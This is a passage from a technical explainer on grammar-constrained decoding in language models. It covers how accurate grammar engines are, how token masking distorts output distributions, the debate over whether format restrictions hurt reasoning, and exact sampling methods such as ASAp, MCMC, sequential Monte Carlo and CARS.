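A mask can be under-constrained, allowing text that breaks the schema, or over-constrained, blocking valid text. Geng and colleagues tested for both errors with an official test suite that covers 45 categories of JSON Schema features. XGrammar had compilation errors in only 3 categories but was under-constrained in 38, while Guidance had compilation errors in 25 and was under-constrained in 1. A compilation error is the safer failure, because the developer learns immediately that the engine will not enforce the schema.

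Those figures describe engines from early 2025. *Comparing the Quality of Structured Generation Engines* tested later versions on 5,047 of the schemas, but its author, Picard, writes for .txt, which makes dotjson, one of the three engines compared. Wherever the engines' masks disagreed about a token, the test continued the text from that token and checked whether this produced a valid document.

| Engine | Schemas it failed to compile | Invalid tokens allowed | Valid tokens blocked |
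|---|---|---|---|
| dotjson | 403 | 0 | 0 |
| llguidance | 424 | 429 | 1,470,773 |
| XGrammar | 38 | 3,417,108 | 90,877 |

The counts don't show how many schemas each engine gets wrong, because one mistake can affect thousands of tokens at a single position. The method also misses any error that all three engines share. And .txt decided which disagreements to excuse as deliberate design choices, including 3.4 million of dotjson's own, so dotjson's perfect score deserves some doubt. The result for XGrammar is more convincing, since Geng and colleagues already found that it compiles nearly every schema but leaves some constraints unenforced. A developer can catch the resulting errors by running an ordinary schema validator on the finished text, which takes very little time.

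### What the guarantee leaves out

If an engine computes every mask correctly for a grammar, every finished output belongs to that grammar's language. An output is finished only when it reaches its end marker, and generation often stops at a token limit first. The text `{"valve":"clo` breaks no rule so far, but no program can use it. Masking alone doesn't prevent this, because the grammar can always allow another character in a free-text field. If the grammar limits the depth of nesting and the length of every part, including numbers and the spaces between fields, then the longest valid text is finite and the developer can set the token limit above it. Otherwise the system has to treat a cut-off output as a failure.

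The grammar may also enforce less than the intended rule. A general JSON grammar ensures only that the output is JSON. In *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026), grammars made from individual schemas produced significantly more outputs that fit the schema than a general JSON grammar, but the script that converted schemas into grammars failed on some schemas. Context-free grammars cannot express some other rules, such as the requirement that a program declare every variable before using it.

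*STAGE* (2026) shows that these gaps matter in practice. In one run, XGrammar compiled 798 of 851 test schemas. Adding the grammar to a model already trained for the task lowered the share of outputs that fitted the schema by four percentage points. An exact mask allows only valid finished outputs, so the drop must have come from unsupported schemas, faulty masks or unfinished outputs.

A valid output can still be false. *ClaimDB* (2026), a fact-checking benchmark, has models choose one of three verdicts, and a mask limits the answer to these three even if the model is guessing. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) applies grammars to tool calls from models that generate text by denoising. Every call fitted its schema, but some had the wrong contents. In one, the location should have been "Mariposa, CA", but the model added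 a landmark from the user's message.

A mask can even cause an error of this kind. If the user asks for the valve to be half open, the best reply is that this isn't possible, but the grammar permits only "open" and "closed", so the model has to output one of them. Developers can avoid this by including a refusal in the grammar. One of Guidance's example grammars accepts either an address or a refusal.

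A valid value can still be unsafe. `{"valve":"open"}` fits the schema even while someone is repairing the pipe. A developer who never wants the assistant to open the valve can remove "open" from the list of allowed values, and the mask will then enforce that rule. But a rule that depends on the state of the pipe requires another program to check the pipe and change the grammar before each call. Free-text fields offer even less protection, since a file path field normally accepts the path of any file. A rule about the order of calls requires a component that tracks earlier calls.

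## How does masking tokens change what a language model says?

Masked decoding generally produces valid texts at the wrong frequencies, because the mask doesn't account for how likely the model is to reach a valid ending after each allowed token.

### The exact rule for the next token

Let s be the text so far, and sv the same text with token v added. The future validity of s, written Φ(s), is the probability that the model would complete s into a valid text without masking. For the empty text, Φ equals the acceptance rate Z.

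Under the conditional target, the probability that a text begins with s is the model's own probability of writing s, times Φ(s), divided by Z. Dividing this quantity for sv by the same quantity for s gives the probability of the next token, p(v | s) · Φ(sv) / Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the average future validity after one more token, the rule becomes

target(v | s) = p(v | s) · Φ(sv) / Σ p(w | s) · Φ(sw),

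where the sum runs over all tokens w. A sampler that followed this rule would draw exact samples from the conditional target and never discard one.

Park and colleagues point out that masking uses the same formula but replaces every non-zero Φ with 1. A token after which the model would almost certainly break the constraint therefore gets the same weight as one after which it would almost certainly comply. In *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove that masking agrees with the original formula at a given step only if all allowed tokens have the same future validity. The two always agree where the grammar allows only one token.

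### Seventeen valid strings

Özgü and colleagues give a small example in which a model writes strings of five bits, picking 0 or 1 with equal probability each time, so each of the 32 strings has probability 1/32. The grammar allows 00000 and all 16 strings that start with 1.

| Distribution | 00000 | Each string starting with 1 | Each forbidden string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 1/32 | 1/32 | 1/32 |
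| Conditional target | 1/17 | 1/17 | 0 |
| Masked decoding | 1/2 | 1/32 | 0 |

After a first 0, the model has to write four more zeros to produce a valid string, so the future validity is 1/16. After a first 1, every continuation is valid, so the future validity is 1. The exact rule therefore starts with 0 with probability (1/2 · 1/16) / (1/2 · 1/16 + 1/2 · 1) = 1/17. Masking starts with 0 half the time and then allows only zeros. The 16 strings starting with 1 keep their original probability, while 00000 gets all the probability of the 15 forbidden strings in addition to its own. The total variation distance from the target is 1/2 − 1/17 = 15/34, about 0.44. Reject-and-resample would avoid this error and need only 32/17, about 1.9, draws on average.

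Park and colleagues tried the same grammar on a real model, Mixtral 8x7B. They asked it for a binary string that ends in 1. Without a grammar, about 90% of its strings ended in 1, but with the mask only 30% did. The model was about equally likely to start with 0 or 1, and each time it started with 0 the mask forced it to write 00000. This explains most of the drop. The rest probably comes from the fixed length, because the prompt didn't include the five-bit limit.

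Masking can also reverse which of two answers is more likely. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a shop whose assistant may recommend only items from a list. A user wants "soccer shoes", which are not on the list, but "used soccer shoes" and "soccer gloves" are. Without the mask, the model would write "used soccer shoes" with probability 0.324 and "soccer gloves" with probability 0.06. But it starts with "soccer" 60% of the time, usually followed by "shoes", and the mask then allows only "gloves" as the next word. Masked decoding therefore recommends the gloves with probability 0.6 and the used shoes with probability 0.36.

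### Why nobody can compute future validity exactly

Future validity is a sum over every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰² continuations of just 20 tokens.

Suppose a simple model's next token depends only on the last two tokens, and a finite automaton checks the rule. Then any two unfinished texts with the same length, last two tokens and automaton state have the same future validity, so a program can work backwards from the end and compute the value once for each combination. Park and colleagues explain that this shortcut fails for neural language models because the probability of each token depends on the whole text before it, so the program can't treat two different beginnings as one.

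Future validity is hard to compute for context-free grammars, even when the model makes all tokens equally likely at every step. For texts of n tokens, the future validity after a first token v is then the fraction of texts starting with v that are valid. A program that computed this fraction could count the valid texts of length n, which is a #P-complete problem. Nie and colleagues use this argument to prove that computing future validity is #P-hard for context-free grammars in general.

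If there are few valid texts, a program can list them and run the model on each one. Nie and colleagues did this for sets of up to 2,000 JSON documents. For larger sets, a sampler has to estimate how likely a partial text is to end up valid. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, bases this estimate on its earlier samples.

### How large the distortion can get

The acceptance rate limits the damage. At each step, masking divides the probability of the chosen token by the total probability of the allowed tokens, which is at most 1. A valid text x therefore ends up with the probability

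q(x) = p(x) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ),

where Zₜ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t. So masking never makes a valid text less likely than it was under the model alone. The conditional target doesn't either, since it divides p(x) by Z. The two distributions therefore have at least Z of their probability in common, and the total variation distance between them is at most 1 − Z, provided that masked texts always finish. For the five-bit strings, this limit is 15/32, or about 0.47, compared with the actual 0.44.

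If a model already produces valid output 97.5% of the time for a given prompt, masking can shift its distribution by at most 0.025 from the target. Masking can distort the distribution a lot only when the model often breaks the rule, and resampling also needs many draws in that case.

The KL divergence of the target from the masked distribution, KL(target‖masked), is at most ln(1/Z) for the same reason. Ye and colleagues prove that this limit is close to the worst case, since for any value of Z, some model and set of allowed outputs have a divergence of at least a constant times ln(1/Z). For example, suppose a model starts a text with 0 with probability 0.99 and with 1 otherwise. If texts that start with 0 are valid one time in a million and texts that start with 1 are always valid, Z is about 0.01. Nearly all texts in the conditional target start with 1, but only 1% of the masked texts do,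 so the divergence is about ln(100), or 4.6.

Ye and colleagues prove that bad cases exist for every Z, which is weaker than their claim that the bias is universal, "regardless of language models and tasks". Masking can cause no distortion even when Z is low. Suppose a model nearly always puts a code fence before its JSON, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in Verma's experiment, and any JSON it writes without a fence is valid. Z is then close to zero, yet masking out the fence gives exactly the conditional target.

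Nie and colleagues measured the distance in cases where they could compute the target exactly. Their main subject is speculative decoding, a method of speeding up generation in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The acceptance rule ensures that the output has the same distribution as if the large model had written it alone. With masks on both models, it has the large model's masked distribution, so speculative decoding neither adds to the distortion nor removes any. In 33 combinations of models and grammars, the samples were within 0.007 of the masked distribution in total variation. The distances from the conditional target were much greater:

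| Model | Valid texts | Total variation from target |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Balanced brackets, up to 16 long and 3 levels deep | 0.996 |
| Toy model | The same brackets | 0.418 |
| Qwen3-8B | Small sets of 3 to 24 JSON documents | 0.17 to 0.68 |
| Random bits, 70% ones | 30 bits with at most 15 ones | 0.909 |

The source of the distortion is clearest in the random bits. Masked decoding writes ones at the usual rate of 70% until it has used all 15, then fills the rest of the string with zeros. The exact rule lowers the probability of a one from the start, to 0.482 at the first position. With the toy model, masking made the bracket strings too deeply nested and too long, averaging 5.85 characters instead of 2.77.

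The distance of 0.996 is less alarming than it looks. Qwen3-8B almost never writes a bare string of balanced brackets, so its acceptance rate was around one in ten million. In a later run, where the distance was even closer to 1, more than 99.99% of the conditional target's probability was on the empty string. A faithful sampler would have returned a blank answer nearly every time, which is not what someone asking for brackets would want. The JSON results are more relevant to ordinary use, though they come from sets of 24 documents or fewer, far smaller than what most schemas allow.

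### Can masking make a right answer less likely?

In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) apply the formula for q(x) to a single correct answer. They hold the prompt and any reasoning before the answer fixed, and assume that the correct answer satisfies the constraint. Masking then can't make that answer less likely than it was under the model alone, and makes it more likely if the mask removes probability at any step. At temperature zero, if the model's own output is valid, the mask never removes the most probable token, so the output stays the same.

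The theorem is consistent with the fall from 90% to 30% in Park and colleagues' test, because it compares masking with an unconstrained model whose invalid answers all count as wrong. The 90% included strings of every length, even those the grammar forbids because they aren't five bits long.

More tolerant scoring can change the result. If a person or a second model picks out the right answer from badly formatted text, the unconstrained model gets credit for outputs the mask would have prevented, and masking may score lower. Masking can also do worse than resampling. If the right answer is 10101, the five-bit model gives it with probability 1/32 with or without the mask, but 1/17 under reject-and-resample.

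The theorem doesn't show what happens if the mask also applies to the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues note that a constraint can raise or lower accuracy if it excludes some good lines of reasoning along with some bad ones.

### The 2024 dispute over format restrictions

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) started the debate in *Let Me Speak Freely?* by testing five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 3 8B. The models answered in ordinary language, in a format that the prompt asked for, or in "JSON mode", a setting offered by model providers. Accuracy on reasoning tasks, such as joining the last letters of several names (Last Letter), generally fell as the format became stricter. On classification tasks, where the model picks from a list of labels, JSON mode was often at least as good as ordinary language.

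Some of Tam and colleagues' own results suggest that masking was not the main cause. In JSON mode, all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's Last Letter responses put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model had to answer before reasoning. In another test, which used no mask, adding a specific schema to prompts that asked for JSON lowered Claude 3 Haiku's average accuracy on school mathematics problems from 87% to 23%.

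They also tested GPT-4o mini with OpenAI's newer schema enforcement, which does constrain decoding with a grammar:

| Task | Ordinary language | Format requested in the prompt | JSON mode | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 94.6% | 87.2% | 87.0% | 91.7% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 82.9% | 81.5% | 76.4% | 81.8% |
| Last Letter | 83.1% | 84.7% | 76.0% | 86.1% |

On all three tasks, enforcing the schema gave higher accuracy than only asking for a format, although the difference on shuffled objects was negligible. This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that stricter formats do more harm.

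The reply, Kurt's *Say What You Mean*, came in November 2024 from .txt, which develops Outlines and so also has a stake in this question. Kurt objected that Tam and colleagues had used different prompts for the formats they compared. One JSON-mode prompt told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool, giving a schema or mentioning JSON. Kurt also argued that JSON mode can't test masking, because it is a product of fine-tuning and guarantees nothing about the output.

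Kurt then reran the three reasoning tasks on LLaMA 3 8B with better prompts. Accuracy was 78% with enforced structure and 77% without it on school mathematics, 77% and 73% on Last Letter, and 44% and 41% on shuffled objects. The Last Letter test has 150 questions, so the gap there is about six answers. These results are good evidence that enforcing structure doesn't greatly reduce accuracy, but not much evidence that it improves it.

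The reply also shows how much the scoring method affects measured accuracy. Kurt took one set of recorded responses from the original experiment and extracted the final answers in three ways. A strict text pattern gave 35% accuracy, the language model that Tam and colleagues had used gave 57%, and a more flexible set of patterns gave 61%.

### Leaving no room to reason

A grammar that allows only the final answer can harm accuracy for a different reason. It forbids the intermediate steps that language models write out to solve many problems. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on what a model can do without those steps.

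The proof concerns transformers, the usual type of network in language models, with a fixed number of layers. The model makes one pass through these layers for each new token. Earlier work had shown that a circuit of fixed depth can reproduce a single pass, whatever the length of the input. A grammar that allows only finitely many answers limits the number of passes, so a fixed-depth circuit can still reproduce the whole computation. Computer scientists widely believe that these circuits can't solve some problems, such as deciding whether a path leads from one point of a directed graph to another. If they are right, no model of this kind can solve that problem in general when the grammar allows only "yes" or "no". But with enough intermediate tokens, a suitable model of the same kind can carry out any computation step by step.

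The limit comes from the short output, so it also applies to a model that follows an instruction to reply in one word, even without a mask. The proof also doesn't cover grammars with infinitely many outputs, such as a JSON schema with an unlimited free-text field for reasoning. Banerjee and colleagues address the limit by putting a reasoning section before the answer grammar. Their system lets the model write freely and applies the mask only between markers that enclose a formal expression.

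Their experiments make it possible to separate masking from room to reason. Nine open-weight models solved word problems whose answers are algebraic expressions. Their average accuracy was:

| | No mask | Mask on the expression |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 27.0% | 28.3% |
| Reasoning first | 31.6% | 36.7% |

Masking didn't lower the average in either row, and models did better when they could reason first. Some of masking's benefit probably comes from extra information, since the constraint also limited expressions to variables from the problem.

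### Tests from 2026

Newer experiments measure the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. *The Format Tax* tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic problems, using the same prompt with and without a mask and with hidden reasoning turned off. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 points for the mask. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed one from the prompt alone.

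The prompt also affected writing, even without a mask. When five models had to write in LaTeX, a markup language for documents, a judge model rated their work 4.8 to 15.7 points lower. Removing the markup before judging made little difference overall, so the writing itself was worse.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* found the opposite pattern on 200 school mathematics problems. Asking for JSON lowered accuracy only slightly or even raised it, while masking tokens to enforce the grammar lowered it by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. Hidden reasoning was off here too, so the models had to fit any working inside the JSON. *The Format Tax* also tested Qwen3-8B, on harder mathematics problems, where asking for JSON lowered accuracy by 9.1 points and masking lowered it by another 6.5. The relative size of the two effects evidently depends on the task as well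 as the model, and an average over several models can hide a large loss for one of them.

Nguyen and colleagues ran the most tightly controlled comparison. They let six small Qwen models reason freely about Last Letter problems, then had a second model extract the final answer from the same reasoning with and without a mask. The mask raised accuracy for all six, by 2.8 to 5.8 points. However, besides enforcing a format, their masks encoded facts about what a valid answer looks like, and such constraints gave the most consistent gains across the study. A developer who knows that the answer must be a whole number, for example, can gain accuracy by putting this in the grammar.

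In several of these studies, letting the model reason before the format applies recovers most of the loss. In *The Format Tax*, this worked both when the model answered in plain text and reformatted the answer in a second call, and when it wrote a hidden reasoning trace first. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) uses a single call and leaves the model unconstrained until it produces a trigger token.

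Stronger models often need no such help. In *The Format Tax*, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost almost nothing on average when the prompt asked for a format, and sometimes gained. But GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on mathematics fell by 59.4 points when the service enforced an XML grammar, compared with 2.7 points when the prompt only asked for XML. Enforcing JSON caused no loss on the same problems.

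*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) proposes that models differ because formatting while reasoning uses some of a model's capacity, which matters only if the model has none to spare. In its tests, Claude Sonnet scored about 89% with or without structured output, while the smaller Claude Haiku lost 36 points. A prose prompt with the same information as the JSON instructions didn't produce this loss, so prompt length wasn't the cause. Having the weaker models reason first and format afterwards recovered 80% to 87% of the loss. If this explanation is right, strong models should also lose accuracy on problems hard enough to use their full capacity. The paper describes its results for leading models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science only as "directionally consistent" with this prediction.

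## Can constrained text be sampled without that distortion?

An exact sampler would weight each candidate token by the probability that the finished text will satisfy the constraint if that token is chosen. Nobody can compute this probability exactly for a neural language model, so some methods estimate it, and others generate whole texts and then correct how often each one appears.

The five-bit grammar is a useful test for all of them. It allows 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1, and the model picks each bit at random. Masked decoding returns 00000 half the time, but its probability under the conditional target is 1/17.

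### ASAp: subtracting invalid probability as it turns up

Park and colleagues designed ASAp (adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures) to start out as masked decoding and improve with use:

1. Give every prefix an estimated future validity of 1 if it can still become valid, and 0 if it can't.
2. Generate a text, weighting each token by the model's probability times the estimate for the prefix it would create.
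3. Work backwards from the end of the text. At each position, replace the estimate by the average of the estimates one token further on, weighted by the model's probabilities. Forbidden tokens count as zero.
4. Keep the new estimates and return to step 2.

In the five-bit example, the sampler starts with 0 half the time until it first draws 00000. The backward pass then sets the estimate for 0000 to 1/2, for 000 to 1/4, for 00 to 1/8 and for 0 to 1/16. These are the true values, so every later sample follows the conditional target. By the tenth sample, the probability of drawing 00000, averaged over runs, is within 0.001 of 1/17.

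Park and colleagues prove that the estimates never fall below the true future validity and converge to it as the number of samples grows. With a realistic grammar, though, convergence can take thousands of samples, and the early ones can be worse than those from masking. The estimates fall only for prefixes the sampler has visited, which pushes it towards untried prefixes, whose estimates are still 1. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, for example, 100 ASAp samples of database test files were further from the target than masked samples.

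Park and colleagues compared ASAp with masking in 2024 on Mistral 7B, drawing 2,000 samples per task with each method. Most tasks were to write a short program that meets a logical specification using only the operations in a given grammar. On a task that involved combining parts of names, ASAp produced 1,588 correct programs and masking produced 12. On another, which involved turning full names into initials, ASAp produced 69 and masking produced 363. On the initials task, ASAp converged slowly and masking happened to favour the model's most likely output.

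The overall results were also mixed. ASAp's programs were correct 38% more often than masking's on tasks about strings of bits, but 73% less often on text-processing tasks that both methods could solve. Sampling more faithfully raises accuracy only when the model itself gives correct answers a high probability and the estimates have become accurate.

### Markov chain Monte Carlo: offering replacements

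*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* corrects whole texts instead of single tokens. It uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which keeps one valid text and repeatedly considers replacing it:

1. Draw a text x by masked decoding.
2. Cut x at some position and complete what is left by masked decoding. This gives a candidate y.
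3. Replace x by y with probability min(1, [p(y) · r(x | y)] / [p(x) · r(y | x)]), where r(y | x) is the probability of proposing y when the current text is x.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then return the current text.

Step 3 should compare probabilities under the conditional target, p(x)/Z and p(y)/Z, but Z cancels, so the algorithm needs only quantities that the model already supplies.

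The simplest variant always cuts at the start, so it rewrites the whole text. The acceptance probability depends on how much probability the mask removed from the current text and the new one. For 00000, the mask removed half the probability at each of four positions, leaving a factor of 1/16. For a string that starts with 1, it removed nothing. The sampler therefore always accepts a move away from 00000 but accepts a move to it with probability 1/16. The probability of 00000 falls from 0.50 to 0.27 after one step, 0.16 after two and 0.10 after three. After nine steps it is within 0.001 of 1/17.

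The paper proves that the total variation distance from the target shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows, provided the cut can fall at the start of the text. In tests on bit-string programs with Llama 3.1 8B, ten steps of the restarting variant lowered the measured KL divergence to about a fifth of masking's. Variants that usually kept part of the text lowered it only to about half, probably because masking often goes wrong in the first few tokens, which those variants seldom redraw. The exact ratios mean little because the measurements use the original model as the reference, which adds the same constant, −log Z, to every divergence.

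The same paper also tested the method on fuzzing, in which a program mutates a set of starting files to find inputs that make other software fail. On the SQLite database engine, the fuzzing program reached 28.3% of the code's branches when it started with files from masked decoding, 29.9% with files from ASAp, and 33.7% with files from the best MCMC variant. With two MCMC steps instead of ten, coverage was about the same as with masking.

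However, the MCMC variants closer to the target had slightly lower coverage, so the most faithful sample is evidently not always the best set of test files. MCMC also has no built-in signal that it has run long enough, as Parys and colleagues point out, so users must choose the number of steps without knowing how much distortion remains.

### Sequential Monte Carlo: growing several texts at once

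Sequential Monte Carlo corrects the distribution while the texts are still unfinished. It grows a group of texts, called particles, in parallel:

1. Extend each particle by one token, using masked decoding.
2. Multiply each particle's weight by the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens at that step.
3. Draw a new group from the old one, with replacement, choosing particles in proportion to their weights. Then reset the weights.
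4. Repeat until all the texts are finished.

In the five-bit example, about half the particles start with 0. At each of the next four bits, these particles get a weight of 1/2, because the mask has removed half the model's probability, while the others keep a weight of 1. Resampling gradually replaces the particles that start with 0 with copies of those that start with 1. The share of 00000 approaches 1/17 as the number of particles grows. With only one particle, resampling has no effect, so the method is the same as ordinary masked decoding.

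Step 2 requires the total probability of the allowed tokens, which a grammar engine can work out from its mask. But if checking a token means running a program, checking all 128,000 tokens at every step is too slow. For these cases, adaptive weighted rejection sampling (AWRS), by Lipkin and colleagues, draws tokens one at a time and crosses off the invalid ones until one passes. This usually takes only a few checks but does not give the total, so AWRS estimates it from the pattern of rejections. The estimate is correct on average, which is enough for the particles to converge to the target as their number grows.

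### Approximately Aligned Decoding: how far to go back

When a sampler draws a forbidden token, masking redraws only that token, while reject-and-resample discards the whole text. Approximately Aligned Decoding, by Melcer and colleagues, can discard just part of the text. It first removes the error from the distribution, as ASAp does, which slightly changes the probabilities of the earlier tokens. It then goes through the text from the start and keeps each token with probability min(1, new probability / old probability). It replaces the first token it rejects with one drawn from the tokens that have become more likely, and continues generating from there.

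Suppose the five-bit sampler has written 01, which no valid string starts with. Removing 01 lowers the probability that the first bit is 0 from 1/2 to 1/3. The sampler therefore keeps the 0 with probability 2/3 and otherwise changes it to 1, whereas masking would always keep the 0.

This acceptance rule comes from speculative decoding, where it introduces no distortion. The same would be true here if the sampler applied it to ordinary draws from the old distribution. But the sampler applies it only to texts that have just hit an error, which are not typical draws, so the result is approximate. In Melcer and colleagues' experiments, the method did about as well as undistorted sampling with far less computation. It is best suited to rules that a long text almost always breaks somewhere, such as a ban on a common letter, because it doesn't discard a whole page over one word.

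### CARS: rejection sampling that doesn't repeat its mistakes

Constrained adaptive rejection sampling (CARS), which Parys and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, stores invalid probability much as ASAp does, but it never masks a position it hasn't visited before. If the model breaks the rule there, CARS discards the text, which makes every accepted sample exact.

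CARS stores what it finds in a trie, a tree in which texts with the same beginning share a branch. Each prefix s in the tree has a value c(s), the probability that the model, continuing from s, avoids every invalid prefix found so far. At first, no invalid prefixes are known and c is 1 everywhere. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a text, choosing each token v with probability p(v | s) · c(sv) / c(s).
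2. Check the text. Return it if it is valid and discard it otherwise.
3. In both cases, go back over the valid part of the text. At each position, ask the parser which next tokens are forbidden, and add all of them to the tree with c = 0.
4. Update the tree up to its root. When c falls by some amount at sv, it falls at s by that amount times p(v | s).

Suppose the first five-bit draw is 00010, which becomes invalid at its fourth bit. An older method, adaptive rejection sampling, records only the prefix 0001. CARS also records 01 and 001, because the parser forbids a 1 at the second and third bits too.

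| Invalid prefixes recorded | c at the root | First bit is 0 | Each valid string | Next draw is valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1/2 | 1/32 | 53% |
| 0001 (adaptive rejection sampling) | 15/16 | 7/15 | 1/30 | 57% |
| 01, 001, 0001 (CARS) | 9/16 | 1/9 | 1/18 | 94% |
| 01, 001, 0001, 00001 | 17/32 | 1/17 | 1/17 | 100% |

In every row, all 17 valid strings have the same probability, as they do in the conditional target. This is the core of the proof that CARS is exact. Whatever the tree contains, the sampler draws each text x that hasn't been ruled out with probability p(x) / c(root). The divisor is the same for every text, and the tree never rules out a valid one, so valid texts keep the relative probabilities they have under the model. Discarding the invalid draws therefore gives samples from the conditional target. This holds from the first accepted sample, so users don't need to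 wait for the method to converge.

The chance that a draw is valid is Z / c(root), which never goes down because c(root) can only fall. Parys and colleagues also prove that the expected amount of probability removed never increases from one draw to the next. A user who runs short of memory can therefore stop updating the tree after the first hundred or so samples and lose little speed, and the samples remain exact.

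The proof requires that the parser never marks a valid prefix as invalid. The parser may miss invalid prefixes, or skip positions where checking takes too long, as long as the final check catches every invalid text. Each tree works for only one prompt, because the model's probabilities change with the prompt. CARS therefore helps most when someone wants many outputs from the same prompt.

Step 3 is much more powerful with a real vocabulary than with two bits. On one programming task, a single query to the parser ruled out 128,255 of the 128,256 possible first tokens. Over 1,000 draws, CARS recorded about 764 million forbidden tokens, and only 374 of these were where a rejected text had failed. In profiling runs, running the model took about 76% of the time, checking the grammar 18% and maintaining the tree 4%. Memory is a bigger problem. The median run needed 431 megabytes for its tree, but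 one planning task needed 285 gigabytes.

### How much CARS saves

Parys and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to translate 1,034 questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. They counted a translation as correct if the resulting query returned the right data.

| Method | Accuracy | Draws per query |
|---|---|---|
| Masked decoding | 0.525 | 1.00 |
| Reject-and-resample | 0.576 | 2.06 |
| Adaptive rejection sampling | 0.574 | 1.39 |
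| CARS | 0.578 | 1.11 |
| MCMC, ten steps | 0.569 | 10.00 |
| AWRS, ten particles | 0.567 | 10.00 |

The three exact methods sample from the same distribution, so their accuracies should agree, and they do to within the noise. CARS needs fewer draws, averaging 1.11 per query compared with 2.06 for plain resampling. Its first draw for each query is an ordinary draw from the model, so at most 11% of first draws failed. To average 2.06, plain resampling must have taken about ten extra draws on each of those hard queries. Nearly all of CARS's saving therefore comes from a small group of queries.

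The 5.3-point accuracy gap between masking and CARS is plausible for the same reason. Masking can shift a prompt's distribution by at most 1 − Z, which averages no more than 0.11 over these queries. Masking seems to have given wrong answers to a large share of the queries where it made any difference. The gap was similar with two Qwen2.5 models.

The second experiment asked for molecules in a standard text notation. To collect 100 different valid molecules, CARS needed 183 draws on average and plain resampling 793. This average covers three chemical classes, and the saving comes almost entirely from one of them:

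| Chemical class | Reject-and-resample | CARS |
|---|---|---|
| Acrylates | about 2,100 (extrapolated) | 277 |
| Chain extenders | 105 | 108 |
| Isocyanates | 139 | 132 |

Parys and colleagues extrapolated the figure of 2,100 for acrylates because plain resampling reached its limit of 1,000 draws. For the other two classes, most draws were already valid, so CARS had few invalid ones to remove. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, needed only 432 plain draws to produce 100 acrylates, so part of the gain from CARS disappears as models improve.

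Parys and colleagues also generated starting files for fuzzing, allowing each method up to 2,000 draws to collect 100 valid files. For XML, with Llama 3.1 8B, CARS needed 440 draws, while plain resampling and adaptive rejection sampling both reached the limit before collecting 100 valid files. The fuzzer then reached about 7,980 lines of code with files from CARS, 7,960 with those from MCMC and 7,120 with those from masking. CARS's lead over masking is substantial, but its lead over MCMC is well within the margin of error.

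The test files for SQLite were harder. When the prompt included the grammar, CARS reached the limit of 2,000 draws without finishing with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Parys and colleagues write that no exact method finished with either Qwen model, but their detailed results show CARS finishing with Qwen2.5 14B after about 1,883 draws. With Llama, a simpler version of CARS that records only forbidden first tokens finished in 1,560 draws. This is surprising because full CARS removes everything the simpler version does and more.

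An earlier version of this task was even harder because every file had to contain a particular timeout command that the prompt never mentioned. Plain resampling produced no valid files in 2,000 draws, and fewer than 0.1% of CARS's draws were valid. Parys and colleagues report this failure in an appendix, but they used a feasible task for their main comparison, so it leaves out the conditions in which CARS does worst.

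CARS works poorly when the model almost never writes valid text, or when errors occur late and in many unrelated places. If a rule concerns only the twentieth token, each failed draw rules out only one 19-token beginning, and the next draw will probably have a different one. CARS saves the most when fewer than about half of ordinary draws are valid and the grammar allows few tokens at each position.

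Exact sampling also can't make up for a weak model. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote plans for simulated robots and satellites, only 2.7% of CARS's valid plans began with four workable steps that could still lead to the goal. With masking, the figure was 1.0%.

### Surrogate models: calculating with a simpler model

The methods so far detect invalid text during sampling. A developer can instead prepare, before sampling, an estimate of how likely partial text is to end up valid. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this with a surrogate, a simpler model trained to imitate the language model.

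The surrogate is a hidden Markov model. At each step it is in one of a fixed number of hidden states, and that state alone determines the probabilities of the next token and the next state. If a finite automaton can express the rule, a program can work backwards from the end to calculate the exact probability that the surrogate's continuation will satisfy it. A program can't do this for a neural language model.

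Dang and colleagues trained the surrogate, a hidden Markov model, on two million samples from Llama 3.1 8B. Drawing the samples took about two hours on one graphics processor, and training took up to three more. During generation, they combine the language model's next-token probabilities with the surrogate's probabilities under the constraint, and use sequential Monte Carlo to correct the surrogate's errors.

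They also tested a simpler improvement, a mask that accounts for the token limit. It forbids any token after which the text can no longer end validly within the remaining length, so the system never has to cut off an unfinished output. On tool calls in JSON, ordinary masking with 16 particles produced valid output 95.4% of the time, and the length-aware mask raised this to 100%.

The length-aware mask may be the more useful of the two. On SQL queries with eight particles, accuracy was 67.2% with ordinary masking, 69.0% with the length-aware mask, and 69.1% with the length-aware mask and the surrogate together. The length-aware mask alone made generation 1.10 times slower than unconstrained generation, while adding the surrogate made it 3.1 to 10.2 times slower, depending on the surrogate's size. With a single particle, the surrogate lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 56.2% because there was no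 resampling to correct its errors.

### Estimating future validity from the parser

In August 2026, Özgü and colleagues published SHIM, a correction that takes much less computation. For each candidate next token, a very small model uses the token and the states of the grammar engine's lexer and parser to estimate the probability that the finished text will be valid. The engine then multiplies each allowed token's probability by this estimate.

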